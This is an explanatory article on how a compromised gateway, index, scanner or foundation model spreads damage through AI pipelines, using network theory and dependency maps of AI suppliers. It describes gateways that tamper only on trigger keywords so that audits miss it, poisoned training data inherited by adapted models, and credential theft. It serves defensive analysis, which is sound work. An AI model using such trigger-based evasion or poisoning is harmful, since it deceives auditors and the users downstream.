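# How the compromise of a central component spreads through connected AI models

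## What connected AI pipelines share, and how damage passes between them

Few companies that sell an AI product build all of it. The maker of a customer-service assistant typically rents a large language model from one firm, keeps its documents in another firm's database, and joins the two with free software from the internet. Each separately supplied part is a component, and a pipeline is a set of components in which some use the output of others as input. The joint government guidance in NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) sorts components into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services.

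Even counting only software, a complete AI system can depend on thousands of components. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examines 48 open-source projects that together could make up such a system and traces the software they need to run. The projects list 4,664 direct dependencies. Including the dependencies of those dependencies, the total is 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. Many products depend on the same packages, the same few models and the same services, so an attacker who takes over one popular component may reach products whose makers have never heard of it. How far the damage spreads depends on how the components connect.

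### One request through a pipeline

Suppose an employee of an insurance firm asks the firm's assistant whether a policy covers flood damage to a rented garage. The program the employee sees, called the application, usually sends the question to a gateway (also called a router), a service between applications and model providers. The gateway checks the application's credential, picks an account with a provider, attaches the secret key for that account and forwards the request. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists practical reasons developers use a gateway: one place to manage keys, lower cost, a fallback when a provider is down, and a single address for many models. But the gateway handles every prompt and reply as readable text. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the application's encrypted connection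 ends at the gateway, which opens a second one to the provider.

An embedding model first turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Similar texts have embeddings that lie close together. The firm has already run the same model over passages from its policy documents and stored the results in an index. In the retrieval step, the system finds the passages whose embeddings are nearest to the question's and gives them to a language model as context. The index works only with the embedding model that produced it, because another model's numbers are meaningless there. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no software tool enforces this pairing, and an operator who updates the embedding model but not the index will keep serving poor passages without any obvious error.

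The question and passages then go back through the gateway to a foundation model, a large general model that many products call or adapt. A simple question needs no further steps, but a harder one may go to an orchestrator, an agent or program that assigns tasks to other agents, called workers, and combines their results. An agent here is a model that runs in a loop and can use tools. In Claude Research, a feature from the AI company Anthropic, a lead agent analyses the user's request, devises a strategy and starts several sub-agents that search in parallel, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*. Each worker makes its own model calls, perhaps through the same gateway and over the same index, and writes text that the orchestrator takes as input. Some workers also take actions, such as a coding agent that runs commands on the developer's machine with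 the developer's authority, so a tampered reply can cause harmful actions as well as misinform.

### Hubs, chokepoints, single points of failure and reach

A dependency graph is a diagram of these connections, with components as nodes and an arrow from each supplier to its users. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) also draw arrows from supplier to user in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (though their nodes are organisations), whereas Cesarano and Monperrus draw them from user to supplier. Supplier-to-user arrows suit this subject better because damage mostly travels in that direction.

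Four properties of a node are easy to confuse:

- A hub has far more links than the average node.
- A chokepoint is a node that many dependency paths must pass through, whether or not it has many direct links.
- A single point of failure is a part with no substitute, so that the whole system stops when it stops.
- The reach of a node is the number or share of components that it can affect if an adversary controls it, directly or through others.

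Formally, the reach of a component *v* is the number of components that some path of arrows leads to from *v*. In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) used this measure on npm, the public library of JavaScript packages, and left the package itself out of the count. They also show why averages mislead, using two arrangements of six packages. In one, five packages depend on the sixth, and the largest reach is 5. In the other, which has longer chains and less concentration, the largest reach is 3. The average reach is 5/6 in both.

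In this example, six applications use the same gateway, and five of them read the same document index. Four each run on their own descendant of one base model, meaning a copy adapted with further training. The counts below cover only applications, and each compromised application counts as one.

| Part | Direct links to users | Reach (applications) | If the part stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 6 | 6 | All six lose access to their models |
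| Index | 5 | 5 | Five lose their documents |
| Base model | 4 (the adapted copies) | 4 | The adapted copies keep running |
| One application | 0 | 1 | Only that application stops |
| Security scanner | 1 | 6 | The existing gateway keeps running |

The scanner in the last row is a tool that the gateway's developers use to check their code for flaws. Every new version of the gateway has to pass through it before release, so an attacker who controls it may be able to alter the release or steal the passwords that the developers use to publish one. Its reach is six, the same as the gateway's. Yet a ranking by number of links would put it near the bottom, because its only link is to the gateway, and it is not a single point of failure for the service.

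If all six applications can switch between two gateways, neither gateway is a single point of failure, but an attacker who controls either one may still affect all six. Spare capacity helps during outages but doesn't by itself reduce the number of applications an attacker can reach.

These figures depend on how one draws the arrows. The base model's reach is four only because the gateway returns each reply to the application that sent the request. If the gateway cached replies and reused them for all applications, a corrupted reply could also appear in the other two applications, and the base model's reach would be six. Reach is also an upper limit, because a path shows only that damage can pass along it. A component on the path may reject bad input or never use the part that the attacker changed.

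### Failure and compromise

A failure is an accident in which a component stops working or makes an error. In a compromise, an adversary controls or has corrupted the component, which usually keeps working. Zimmermann and colleagues describe a well-known case of each from the npm library. In March 2016 the removal of left-pad, a tiny utility, made a large percentage of all packages unavailable because they depended on it directly or indirectly. In July 2018 an attacker stole the credentials of a maintainer of eslint-scope, a popular package, and used the ordinary update channel to release a version with added code that tried to send users' local files to a remote server.

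In 1982 Lamport, Shostak and Pease pointed out in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that a faulty component may send conflicting information to different parts of a system, a behaviour they thought designers often overlooked. They pictured generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some are traitors. If messages carry no unforgeable signature, agreement despite *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals, so three generals are too few to handle one traitor. A lieutenant who gets the order "attack" from the commander, and hears from the other lieutenant that the order was "retreat", cannot tell which of them is the traitor. The theorem is about parties that compare messages, but the application in a typical AI pipeline gets one reply from one gateway and uses it without having another to compare it with.

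A malicious gateway can substitute a cheaper model, alter the response or invent usage charges and still return a well-formed answer, according to *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026). Xie and colleagues, drawing on an earlier measurement study, add that the gateway can tamper only when a chosen trigger appears, such as a keyword or the name of a tool. An auditor who sends a limited set of test requests will then see only good behaviour.

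AI components make the problem worse because their ordinary faults are also hard to notice. Conventional software with a mismatched part tends to crash or print an error, but an AI system whose index no longer fits its embedding model keeps returning plausible, somewhat worse answers. Monitoring that tracks speed and error rates will show nothing unusual. Operators therefore cannot easily tell whether a drop in quality comes from an accident or an attack, and either may have happened even if they see nothing wrong.

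### Four routes for damage

The most direct route is *inheritance*, in which someone copies or adapts a flawed model or package and gets the flaw with it. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) starts from the base model's parameters. Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of another, and merging averages the parameters of several models, so a merged model can inherit flaws from every one of them. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, warned that poisoned training data in a foundation model might affect all the applications adapted from it. They cited an experiment by Carlini and Terzis in which altering as few as two of three million training examples was enough for a targeted attack on a model that matches images with text. Later training can preserve a flaw or weaken it. A digital fingerprint can prove that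 a model file is the one its maker released, but not that the model is free of flaws. Nobody can check by repeating the training and comparing the result, because two honest training runs give different parameters.

Damage can also pass between models without any copying of software, when one model's output becomes another's input. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for tracking risk among AI agents, represents them as a graph, with an arrow wherever one agent uses another's output or calls it as a tool. If an agent fails its tests, every agent downstream of it may be working on corrupted data. The framework requires a graph without loops, which simplifies the mathematics but doesn't always match deployed systems. Developers feed logs and user feedback from these systems back into training, so a component at the end of the chain can affect one at the start. RAND's *How AI Architecture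 Shapes Security Risk*, a guide from the American research institute, lists passing model outputs to other systems without validation among common weaknesses. It also asserts, without figures, that most real-world failures begin in orchestration and "glue code" rather than in the model.

A *shared vulnerability* can affect several products even if none of them depends on another. The attacker finds one weakness and uses it against each product separately, without having to corrupt their common supplier. Bommasani and colleagues cite a finding by Wallace and others that a single string of text, added to any input, could make the language model GPT-2 produce a passage chosen in advance. In the six-application example, a trick that works on the base model may well work on its four descendants, even though the attacker has taken over none of the shared parts. A calculation of reach that starts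 from a compromised node will miss this case.

Damage can also spread through *stolen credentials*. A gateway holds the keys to its users' accounts with model providers. The automated systems that build and publish software hold passwords for package libraries, model libraries and live servers, and one such system may serve every stage of an AI product. An intruder who collects these credentials can get into components that the dependency graph shows as unconnected. In 2026, for example, a tampered release of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, collected cloud credentials. Zimmermann and colleagues account for this by also defining a maintainer's reach, which is the combined reach of all the packages that the maintainer can publish. Anything reached through several packages counts once. In the example, someone with the passwords for both the index and the base model reaches five or six applications,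 not nine, because at least three of the six use both.

In real incidents, damage often spreads by several of these routes in turn. Other lists categorize the risks differently. For example, OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes widely used rankings of software risks, has separate entries for the supply chain of AI agents, insecure communication between agents, and cascading failures. But cascading failures are a result that any of the four routes can produce.

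### Where the worry came from

The argument is older than the present generation of AI. In September 2003, *CyberInsecurity*, a report by seven security specialists (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), criticized the dominance of Microsoft Windows, which then made up 94 percent of consumer client software sold in the United States. The specialists called this a monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop. They wrote that recent worms had spread so fast because the worms "did not have to guess much" about the next machine. They argued that spare copies guard against random faults, but that defending against an attack that can reach every computer with the same weakness requires different kinds of computer. The publisher, a trade association, had warned about Microsoft's position during the antitrust case against the company, but it said that the specialists had reached their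 conclusions independently. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of a consulting company after the report came out (CIO Insight, *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006). In March 2006 Microsoft announced that it would scramble code in Windows Vista to make worm attacks harder, which added a little of the missing variety without a second supplier.

Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University applied this concern to AI in 2021, when almost all leading language systems were adaptations of a few foundation models. They called such a model a single point of failure for the applications built on it, and compared its role in security to that of an operating system. Their main example was poisoned data rather than an outage, so by the definitions above they were mostly describing reach.

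They also argued that applications can inherit protection as well as flaws. The maker of a shared layer can usually spend far more on security than the maker of any one application, so a well-defended foundation model could serve as what they called a security "choke point", a place to stop attacks on everything downstream. They had some evidence that this was possible, since a model trained to resist adversarial inputs can keep that resistance when someone adapts it to another task. But the foundation models of 2021 had gained little such resistance from their size.

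## What network theory says about networks with hubs

Around 2000, when computers had made maps of very large networks available, physicists began to work out how a few heavily connected nodes affect the rest of a network. Most of their classic results describe a network after some of its nodes are removed, while others describe infections or failures that spread from node to node. Nobody designed these models for AI pipelines, and some of the most famous results apply poorly to such pipelines, so the assumptions deserve as much attention as the numbers.

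### Random losses and targeted removal

The best-known result comes from *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000). The paper compares two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, so the average degree, or number of links per node, is four. One is a random graph, in which pairs of nodes are linked at random and nearly every node has a degree close to the average. In the other, nodes were added one at a time and tended to link to nodes that already had many links. This produces a scale-free network, in which the share of nodes with degree *k* falls as a power of *k*, so most nodes have very few links and a small number have a great many.

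Albert and colleagues deleted nodes at random to imitate failures, and in order from the best connected down to imitate an attack. Randomly deleting 5 percent of the scale-free network's nodes left the average path between the remaining ones as short as before. Deleting the best-connected 5 percent doubled the path length, and at about 18 percent the network broke into small fragments. Real networks behaved similarly. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, randomly removing 2.5 percent had no effect on path length, whereas removing the best-connected 2.5 percent more than tripled it, and the network fell apart at about 3 percent. A sample of 325,729 web pages fell apart after losing the 6.7 percent with the most outgoing links.

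In a scale-free network, almost any node picked at random has only one or two links, and few paths run through it. An attacker who knows the network's structure can instead target the hubs, which many paths run through.

### Where the breaking point lies

Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, turned this into a formula for any network whose nodes are otherwise connected at random. Start at some node and follow one of its links. The node at the other end is probably better connected than average, because a node with ten links is ten times as likely to turn up this way as a node with one. Its expected degree is

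*K* = E[*k*²] / E[*k*],

the average of the squared degrees divided by the average degree. One of its links is the one just followed, which leaves *K* − 1 to explore. If *K* − 1 is more than 1, each step opens up more than one new link on average, and the exploration can go on through a large part of the network. If it is less than 1, the exploration soon runs out. So a connected piece comparable in size to the whole network exists only when *K* is greater than 2. Molloy and Reed had derived this condition in 1995 by another route, as Cohen and colleagues learned after finishing their paper.

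Now delete a random fraction *f* of the nodes. Each onward link leads to a surviving node with probability 1 − *f*, so the network is on the point of breaking up when (1 − *f*)(*K* − 1) = 1. Rearranged, this gives the threshold

*f* = 1 − 1/(*K* − 1).

In a large random graph with mean degree 4, the degrees follow a Poisson distribution, so E[*k*²] is the square of the mean plus the mean, or 16 + 4 = 20. *K* is therefore 20/4 = 5, and the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75 percent.

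That figure reveals a problem in the original experiment. Albert and colleagues had reported that their random graph, also of mean degree 4, fell apart at about 28 percent under both random loss and attack. *Nature* published an erratum to the article in January 2001. Albert and Barabási's later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* (2002), used the formula of Cohen and colleagues and described both random graphs and scale-free networks as breaking sooner under attack than under random loss. The two kinds of network still respond differently, but the contrast is less stark than in the 2000 article.

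Hubs raise the threshold because their large degrees are squared in E[*k*²]. Suppose a network has 100,000 nodes, of which 99,000 have two links and 1,000 have 202 links. The mean degree is still 4, but E[*k*²] is 412, so *K* is 103 and the threshold is 1 − 1/102, about 99 percent. Removing only the hubs, however, breaks the network into small pieces after a loss of just 1 percent of its nodes. The hubs hold just over half of all link ends, so an ordinary node's one onward link leads to another surviving node only 49.5 percent of the time, and each node leads on to fewer than one other on average.

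Hubs alone do not make a network fragile. If the ordinary nodes have three links each and the hubs have 103, the mean degree is still 4, but the same attack fails. Each ordinary node now has two onward links, of which about 1.5 on average lead to survivors.

| Network (mean degree 4) | *K* | Random loss that breaks it | After losing its best-connected 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph | 5 | 75% | Holds together |
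| 99% of nodes with 3 links, 1% with 103 | 28.75 | 96% | Holds together |
| 99% of nodes with 2 links, 1% with 202 | 103 | 99% | Falls apart |

In a true scale-free network, the largest hub grows with the network, and if the power-law exponent is 3 or less, *K* grows without limit as nodes are added. Cohen and colleagues used an exponent of about 2.5 for the Internet, which makes *K* roughly the cube root of the number of nodes, or about 100 for a million nodes. They concluded that more than 99 percent of the Internet's nodes would have to fail at random before it broke into small, disconnected pieces.

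In a second paper, *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (2001), Cohen, Erez and colleagues applied the same method to targeted removal. Removing the most connected nodes lowers the highest remaining degree and takes links away from the remaining nodes. With an exponent of 2.5, the share of link ends lost is the cube root of the share of nodes removed, so removing the top 1 percent of nodes eliminates about 22 percent of link ends. The network breaks apart once a few percent of nodes are removed.

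These thresholds strictly apply to infinitely large networks. Magnien, Latapy and Guillaume (2009), in *Impact of Random Failures and Attacks on Poisson and Power-Law Random Networks*, simulated networks of 100,000 nodes and counted a network as broken once its largest piece held fewer than 5 percent of the nodes. For one type of power-law network with exponent 2.5, the theory for infinite networks gives a random-loss threshold of 100 percent, but the simulated networks broke after losing 74 percent of their nodes. A random graph with the same mean degree broke at 59 percent, so the hubs made a moderate difference. Magnien and colleagues also tried removing nodes at random while sparing those with a single link, an attack that needs hardly any knowledge of the network. The power-law network then broke at 29 percent.

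Much of the famous resilience of networks with hubs to random failure arises because most of the deleted nodes are at the very edge. Magnien and colleagues judged the classic results true and important but "much less striking than generally thought". They also found that two maps of the Internet responded very differently to the removal of links, apparently because the maps were made using different measurement procedures.

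### When an infection grows

Models of epidemics come closer to compromise, because an infected node stays in the network and affects its neighbours. In the standard version, an infected node passes the infection to each neighbour with probability *β* at every step, and recovers with probability *δ*, after which it can catch the infection again. Write *x* for the chance that a given node is infected. While infections are rare, the chance at the next step is approximately

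(1 − *δ*)*x* + *β* × (the sum of *x* over the node's neighbours).

Look for a pattern of infection that keeps its proportions from step to step. In such a pattern, the sum over a node's neighbours is the same multiple *λ* of the node's own value, whichever node one picks. Each step then multiplies the whole pattern by 1 − *δ* + *βλ*. The largest possible *λ* is the spectral radius of the network, or more exactly of its adjacency matrix, the table of ones and zeros that records which nodes have links to which. An infection therefore grows when

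*β* × spectral radius > *δ*,

and shrinks when the product is smaller than *δ*. *Epidemic Threshold of an SIS Model in Dynamic Switching Networks* (2015) gives the same multiplying factor for a fixed network. The condition goes back to a 2003 paper by Wang, Chakrabarti and colleagues, which *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) cites for it.

Ten nodes can be linked as a star, with one hub and nine outer nodes, or with every node linked to every other. In this example, both networks have a transmission probability of 0.05 and a recovery probability of 0.3. In the star, if the hub has the value 3 and each outer node the value 1, the hub's neighbours add up to 9 and each outer node's only neighbour has the value 3. Each total is three times the node's own value, so the spectral radius is 3. Multiplying it by the transmission probability gives 0.15, which is below the recovery probability,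 so the infection shrinks by 15 percent a step. In the fully linked network, if every node has the value 1, each node's neighbours add up to 9. The spectral radius is therefore 9 and the product is 0.45, so the infection grows by 15 percent a step at first.

Any of the ten nodes can reach all the others in both arrangements, so reach, as the previous section defined it, is the same for both. Yet the infection fades in the star and takes hold in the other arrangement. It can also take hold in a larger star, because a star's radius is the square root of the number of outer nodes. With these probabilities, the infection neither grows nor fades at 36 outer nodes, and it grows when there are more.

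Defenders can also use the condition to decide where to speed up repair. *Heterogeneous Recovery Rates against SIS Epidemics in Directed Networks* (2014) gives a version in which each node has its own recovery rate. In a star with 100 outer nodes and the same probabilities as before, the infection grows, but raising only the hub's recovery probability from 0.3 to 0.84 is enough to make it die out.

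The derivation ignores chance and treats neighbours as independent. According to *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks* (2014), the exact threshold is never lower than the one calculated here but may be higher. An infection below the calculated threshold will therefore die out, and one slightly above it may also die out. According to the same paper, every finite network has a threshold above zero. The popular belief that any rate of spread, however low, leads to a general epidemic in scale-free networks comes from a 2001 result by Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, which holds only in the limit of infinite size.

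### Cascades

In an epidemic, one infected neighbour may be enough to infect a node. In 2002, Duncan Watts proposed a different rule for things like fads, under which a node changes state only when more than a set fraction of its neighbours have changed, and never changes back. If that fraction is 20 percent, a node with four neighbours changes when one of them does, but a node with a hundred neighbours changes only when 21 of them do. Watts called a node vulnerable if a change in one neighbour is enough to change it. A single change can spread through a large share of the network only if the vulnerable nodes are connected to one another in a large cluster.

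Extra links carry the change further, but they also make each node harder to change. Large cascades are possible when the fraction of neighbors that must change before a node does is below a critical value. For a fairly uniform network, *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) puts that value at one divided by the mean degree, or 25 percent for a mean degree of 4. Albert and Barabási report Watts's finding that scale-free networks are much less vulnerable to a random disturbance than random graphs with the same mean degree. The boundary for large cascades isn't sharp in networks of realistic size, however. In simulations with 10,000 nodes, *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) found large cascades where the theory predicted none, because a cascade can jump from one vulnerable cluster to another.

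Overload can spread failures through a network without contagion. In *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, Motter and Lai (2002) assumed that every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them. A node's load is the number of these paths that pass through it, and its capacity is its normal load plus a fixed margin. When a node fails, its traffic moves to other paths. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity also fails, and its traffic is rerouted in turn.

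In scale-free networks of about 5,000 nodes, where each node could carry 20 percent more than its normal load, shutting down the most heavily loaded node affected more than 60 percent of the rest. Even when nodes could carry twice their normal load, the largest connected piece shrank by more than 20 percent. A network of the same size in which every node had three links had no cascade, even with only 5 percent spare capacity. Shutting down a random node usually did little damage in either kind of network.

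Their test on the power grid of the western United States, which has 4,941 nodes, shows that a chokepoint need not be a hub. The grid's nodes have fairly similar numbers of links, and removing the most connected ones caused no large cascade. Removing one heavily loaded node that was not among the best connected cut the largest connected piece to less than half its original size, even when nodes could carry double their normal load.

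A cascade of this kind takes time, which gives operators a chance to intervene. In a later paper, *Cascade control and defense in complex networks* (2004), Motter found that shutting down selected nodes and links right after the first failure drastically reduces the final damage.

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) studies two networks that depend on each other. Its example is a power grid and the communication network that controls it. The computers need electricity, and the power stations need the computers. Each node has a partner in the other network, and it works only if its partner works and it is still attached to the main connected piece of its own network. If some power stations fail, their partner computers stop, which cuts other computers off from the main communication network. The stations that rely on those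 computers then stop as well, and failures keep spreading between the two networks until no more nodes drop out.

For two random graphs with the same mean degree, both collapse when the surviving share of nodes falls below 2.4554 divided by that degree. With a mean degree of 4, this threshold is 61 percent, so randomly losing 39 percent of the nodes destroys both graphs. One such graph on its own collapses after losing 75 percent. The collapse of the two graphs is also abrupt. The calculated share of nodes still working together drops from about 31 percent just before the collapse to essentially none just after it. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains that a single network shrinks gradually to nothing as it nears its threshold.

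Buldyrev and colleagues also found that large differences in how many links nodes have, which protect a single network against random failure, make a coupled pair of networks more fragile. A hub in one network may depend on a node with few links in the other, and the hub fails when that node does.

### How well these models fit AI pipelines

The removal experiments measure how soon the surviving nodes become disconnected from one another, but a compromised component usually keeps working, and every path through it remains open. Someone trying to contain corrupted output wants the nodes to be disconnected. Magnien and colleagues note more generally that connectivity is a benefit on the Internet but a danger when a virus is spreading.

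The removal results are more useful as results about defence, where "removing" a node means securing it so well that it never passes damage on. In the network with 202-link hubs, a defender who picks components at random has to secure about 99 percent of them before the remaining paths break up, but only 1 percent if they pick the hubs. Vaccination works on the same principle. The formula doesn't show whether anyone can secure a hub that well, and the network with three-link nodes suggests that securing hubs may not be enough.

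The result in Albert and colleagues' article most relevant to compromise comes from an illustration of two networks, one random and one scale-free, each with 130 nodes and 215 links. Through direct links, the five best-connected nodes reached 27 percent of the random network and more than 60 percent of the scale-free one.

Nearly all of these models also let damage travel both ways along a link. Links in a dependency graph have a direction, so there are two kinds of hub. An application built on 200 packages has only incoming links, which expose it to 200 suppliers, but an attacker who takes it over may reach nobody else. A package with 200 users has the same degree, but its compromise can spread much further. Albert and Barabási noted that most models ignored direction and that little was known about directed networks. They cited a study of the web in which only 28 percent of pages belonged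 to a core where every page could reach every other. Another 23 percent could be reached from the core but had no path back to it.

The spectral radius is most misleading for a pipeline without loops. If six components are arranged in a row, each supplying the next, damage can never return to a component it has left. The spectral radius is therefore zero, and by the epidemic condition the infection always dies out. But if the first component is compromised and each later one has a 90 percent chance of picking up the damage from the one before, the damage has a 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, chance of reaching the last component. On average, about 3.7 of the five downstream components are affected.

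The condition still holds here, since it determines whether an infection can sustain itself once its source is clean, and in a one-way chain it can't. While the attacker still controls the first component, the spread depends instead on the length of the chain and the chance of passing damage at each step. If the last component also feeds back into the first, for example because the developer trains the first model on logs from the final product, the radius rises from 0 to 1. Damage can then circulate even after someone has repaired the original fault. Groups of agents that answer one another contain many such loops, so the epidemic models suit them better than they suit a supply chain. Later experiments place a compromised agent at different points in such groups.

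The effect of a failure or compromise also depends on how a component combines its suppliers' outputs, which most of the models above leave out. Buldyrev and colleagues allow for a node that needs one or more partners, but their solution covers only the case of one. Albert and Barabási knew of no research that measured how much of a network's robustness comes from redundancy. A small calculation shows how much the method of combining outputs matters. Suppose a component has three suppliers, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of failing or, in a separate calculation, of being compromised. Assume that compromised suppliers all give the same wrong output, which is the worst case.

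| How the component uses its three suppliers | Chance that failures stop it | Chance that it accepts corrupted output |
|---|---|---|
| Needs all three and trusts each | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| Needs any one, and over time uses all three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Follows the majority | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Acts only if all three agree | 27.1% | 0.1% |

A software product that combines three packages belongs in the first row. The second row gives figures for the earlier case of applications that switch between gateways, where spares help only against outages. Requiring agreement has the opposite effect, and it lets any one compromised supplier halt the work by disagreeing. The majority rule is a threshold rule of the kind Watts studied, with the threshold set at one half. All the figures assume that compromises are independent, which is doubtful for models that share training data or a common ancestor.

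Overload cascades are a good model of outages in AI services. If a large provider goes down and its customers all switch to a second one, the second may fail under the extra load. AI providers have had overloads before. But a provider that an attacker has quietly taken over keeps its traffic, so no overload cascade starts. Mutual dependence may matter for both outages and compromises. For example, a cloud company could use an AI agent to run the data centres that the agent's own model depends on. But the figure of 2.4554 comes from a simplified one-to-one pairing and should not be applied to a real pair of systems.

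### Are scale-free networks common?

By the 2010s many researchers assumed that most large real networks are scale-free. Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested this on nearly 1,000 data sets from biology, technology, social life and other fields. They checked whether a power law was statistically plausible for each network's degrees, then sorted the networks by the strength of the evidence. Only a small number qualified as strongly scale-free, and 43 percent showed no direct or indirect evidence of scale-free structure. The evidence was somewhat better for some biological and technological networks. The collection was too unbalanced to support broad conclusions about information networks.

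The replies mostly objected that the test was too strict. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) reports that Voitalov and colleagues found scale-free networks to be "definitely not rare" when they let the degrees of nodes with few links depart from a pure power law. The paper adds its own objection, that a finite network can't follow a power law at the highest degrees because its largest hub can't have more links than there are nodes to link to. Standard statistical tests may therefore reject a network only because it is finite. The paper took smaller samples from each network and checked whether the degrees changed with sample size as a power law with a cut-off would predict, and in many of the networks they did.

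The two sides disagree partly because they define "scale-free" differently. Broido and Clauset show that an exact power law usually describes the data poorly, and their critics show that a looser version often does well. The dispute matters most for claims about infinite networks, such as a random-loss threshold of 100 percent or an epidemic threshold of zero. It matters much less for AI pipelines, which have few major model providers. The network with 202-link hubs isn't scale-free, because its nodes have only two different degrees, yet it withstands 99 percent random loss and breaks when a targeted 1 percent of its nodes are removed. Anyone applying the formulas to a real pipeline needs the degrees and the direction of the links more than the name of the curve that fits the degrees.

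Degrees are hard to measure because every map of AI dependencies is incomplete. *Extended Scale-Free Networks* (2019) cites a result by Stumpf, Wiuf and May that part of a scale-free network is not strictly scale-free. A partial map can therefore misrepresent how unevenly connections are distributed in the whole network. It can also omit the most important dependencies, such as a private contract between two companies or a scanner that only a gateway's developers use.

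## Which organisations and models the others depend on

Since 2025, several research groups have tried to map the real network. Some mapped links between organisations, others between software packages or between models. No map covers all three levels, and a node that is important on one map may look minor on another.

### Organisations

Cen and colleagues mapped the relationships between organisations, starting from 36 large model providers. They searched Google for each provider's name together with words such as "partnership", "investment" or "licensing", one month at a time from November 2022 to October 2026, and collected more than 13,000 news articles, press releases, company blog posts and other public documents. They used a language model to go through each document twice and list who supplies, funds, owns or works with whom. They then dropped organisations that came up fewer than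 three times and relationships that had ended or had no clear direction, which left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. When they compared 50 randomly chosen entries with the original pages, 45 were correct in every detail they checked, one listed an existing relationship as a proposed one, and four had sources that they could no longer check.

Only some of these links can spread a compromise. OpenAI can pass a corrupted model to IBM, which rents its models, but a link that records an investment, such as Amazon's in Anthropic, doesn't transfer models. The most useful links are those the researchers label "provision", meaning that one organisation supplies goods, services or access to another. The map counts a pair of organisations separately for each month in which a document mentions them and for each kind of relationship, so Microsoft and OpenAI alone account for at least 134 links.

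Cen and colleagues measured concentration among the 3,677 companies with established ties to other companies. The Gini coefficient is 0 when every company has the same number of relationships and approaches 1 when one company has them all. Here it is 0.835. The top tenth of companies hold about 80 percent of the relationships, but that tenth is 368 companies. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' shares, gives more weight to the very largest. One divided by this index is the number of equal-sized companies that would be just as concentrated, which is 51 for the whole map.

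| Part of the map | Companies | Gini | Held by the top tenth | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 51 |
| Provision | 1,705 | 0.831 | 79.2% | 40 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 38 |

Compute and models are the most concentrated parts by every measure in the table. But the Gini coefficient depends on how many tiny companies the map includes. If ten companies share all relationships equally, the Gini is 0. Adding ninety companies with almost no relationships raises it to about 0.9 but leaves the equivalent number at about 10. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, since the Gini and the top tenth's share have both trended upward. But the equivalent number has also risen, which means concentration has fallen by that measure.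 Both can happen at once if many small companies join the map while the leaders lose a little of their share.

### Why the ranking depends on the measure

Cen and colleagues ranked the organisations in several ways, and different organisations came first depending on the method. The SpringRank result below covers only provision links, while the other results cover most kinds of established relationship.

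| Measure | What raises an organisation's score | First place |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Many direct links | Google (1,345) |
| Betweenness | Many shortest paths between others run through it | Google |
| PageRank | Links from organisations that themselves score highly | OpenAI |
| Two-hop descendants | Many organisations one or two arrows downstream | NVIDIA (1,817) |
| SpringRank | A position above its customers in the chain | TSMC |

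Degree identifies hubs but doesn't account for the direction of links. PageRank does, but when arrows run from supplier to user, an organisation scores higher if it receives things from important suppliers, as OpenAI receives money and computing power from Microsoft. An organisation can therefore score well without supplying anyone.

The number of two-hop descendants comes closest to measuring reach. NVIDIA has 1,817, about 40 percent of the actors on the map. But a company with one very well-connected customer gains all of that customer's customers as descendants. If only provision links count, Together AI, which hosts open models for other firms, has 78 links compared with 311 for OpenAI, but more two-hop descendants (877 compared with 852). Those 877 organisations do not necessarily use anything that came from Together AI.

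SpringRank treats each arrow as a spring that pulls the supplier one step above its customer, then finds the positions that strain the springs least. TSMC and other chip and computing suppliers are at the top, and government agencies and corporate buyers are at the bottom. The score measures an organisation's position rather than its importance, so Crusoe, with 62 links, ranks above Broadcom, with 206. An attacker might still care about position, because damage that starts high up has more of the chain below it.

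Betweenness, the natural measure for a chokepoint, counts only shortest paths, so it doesn't show whether a path through Google may have an alternative that is one step longer. None of the five measures shows whether others have a way around an organisation. Cen and colleagues also divided the map into communities of organisations that deal mainly with one another, and counted each organisation's neighbours in other communities. For compute, NVIDIA has 165 such neighbours and AMD, in second place, has 48. For models, OpenAI has 213, Google has 177 and Anthropic has 168. On this evidence NVIDIA is the best candidate for a chokepoint, and no single model developer stands out in the same way.

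The choice of seeds, the 36 names the search started from, affects all these results. The fifteen organisations with the highest degree are all seeds, even when only provision links are counted. Big companies do have many partners, but a search for their names would put them at the top even if they had no more partners than others. None of the top six companies in the SpringRank list was a seed, so the search affected that ranking less, although there is less data on those companies. The researchers acknowledge the bias towards large model providers and note that they searched in English, from San Francisco, and could not see private contracts. About 80 percent of the links are each supported by only one document.

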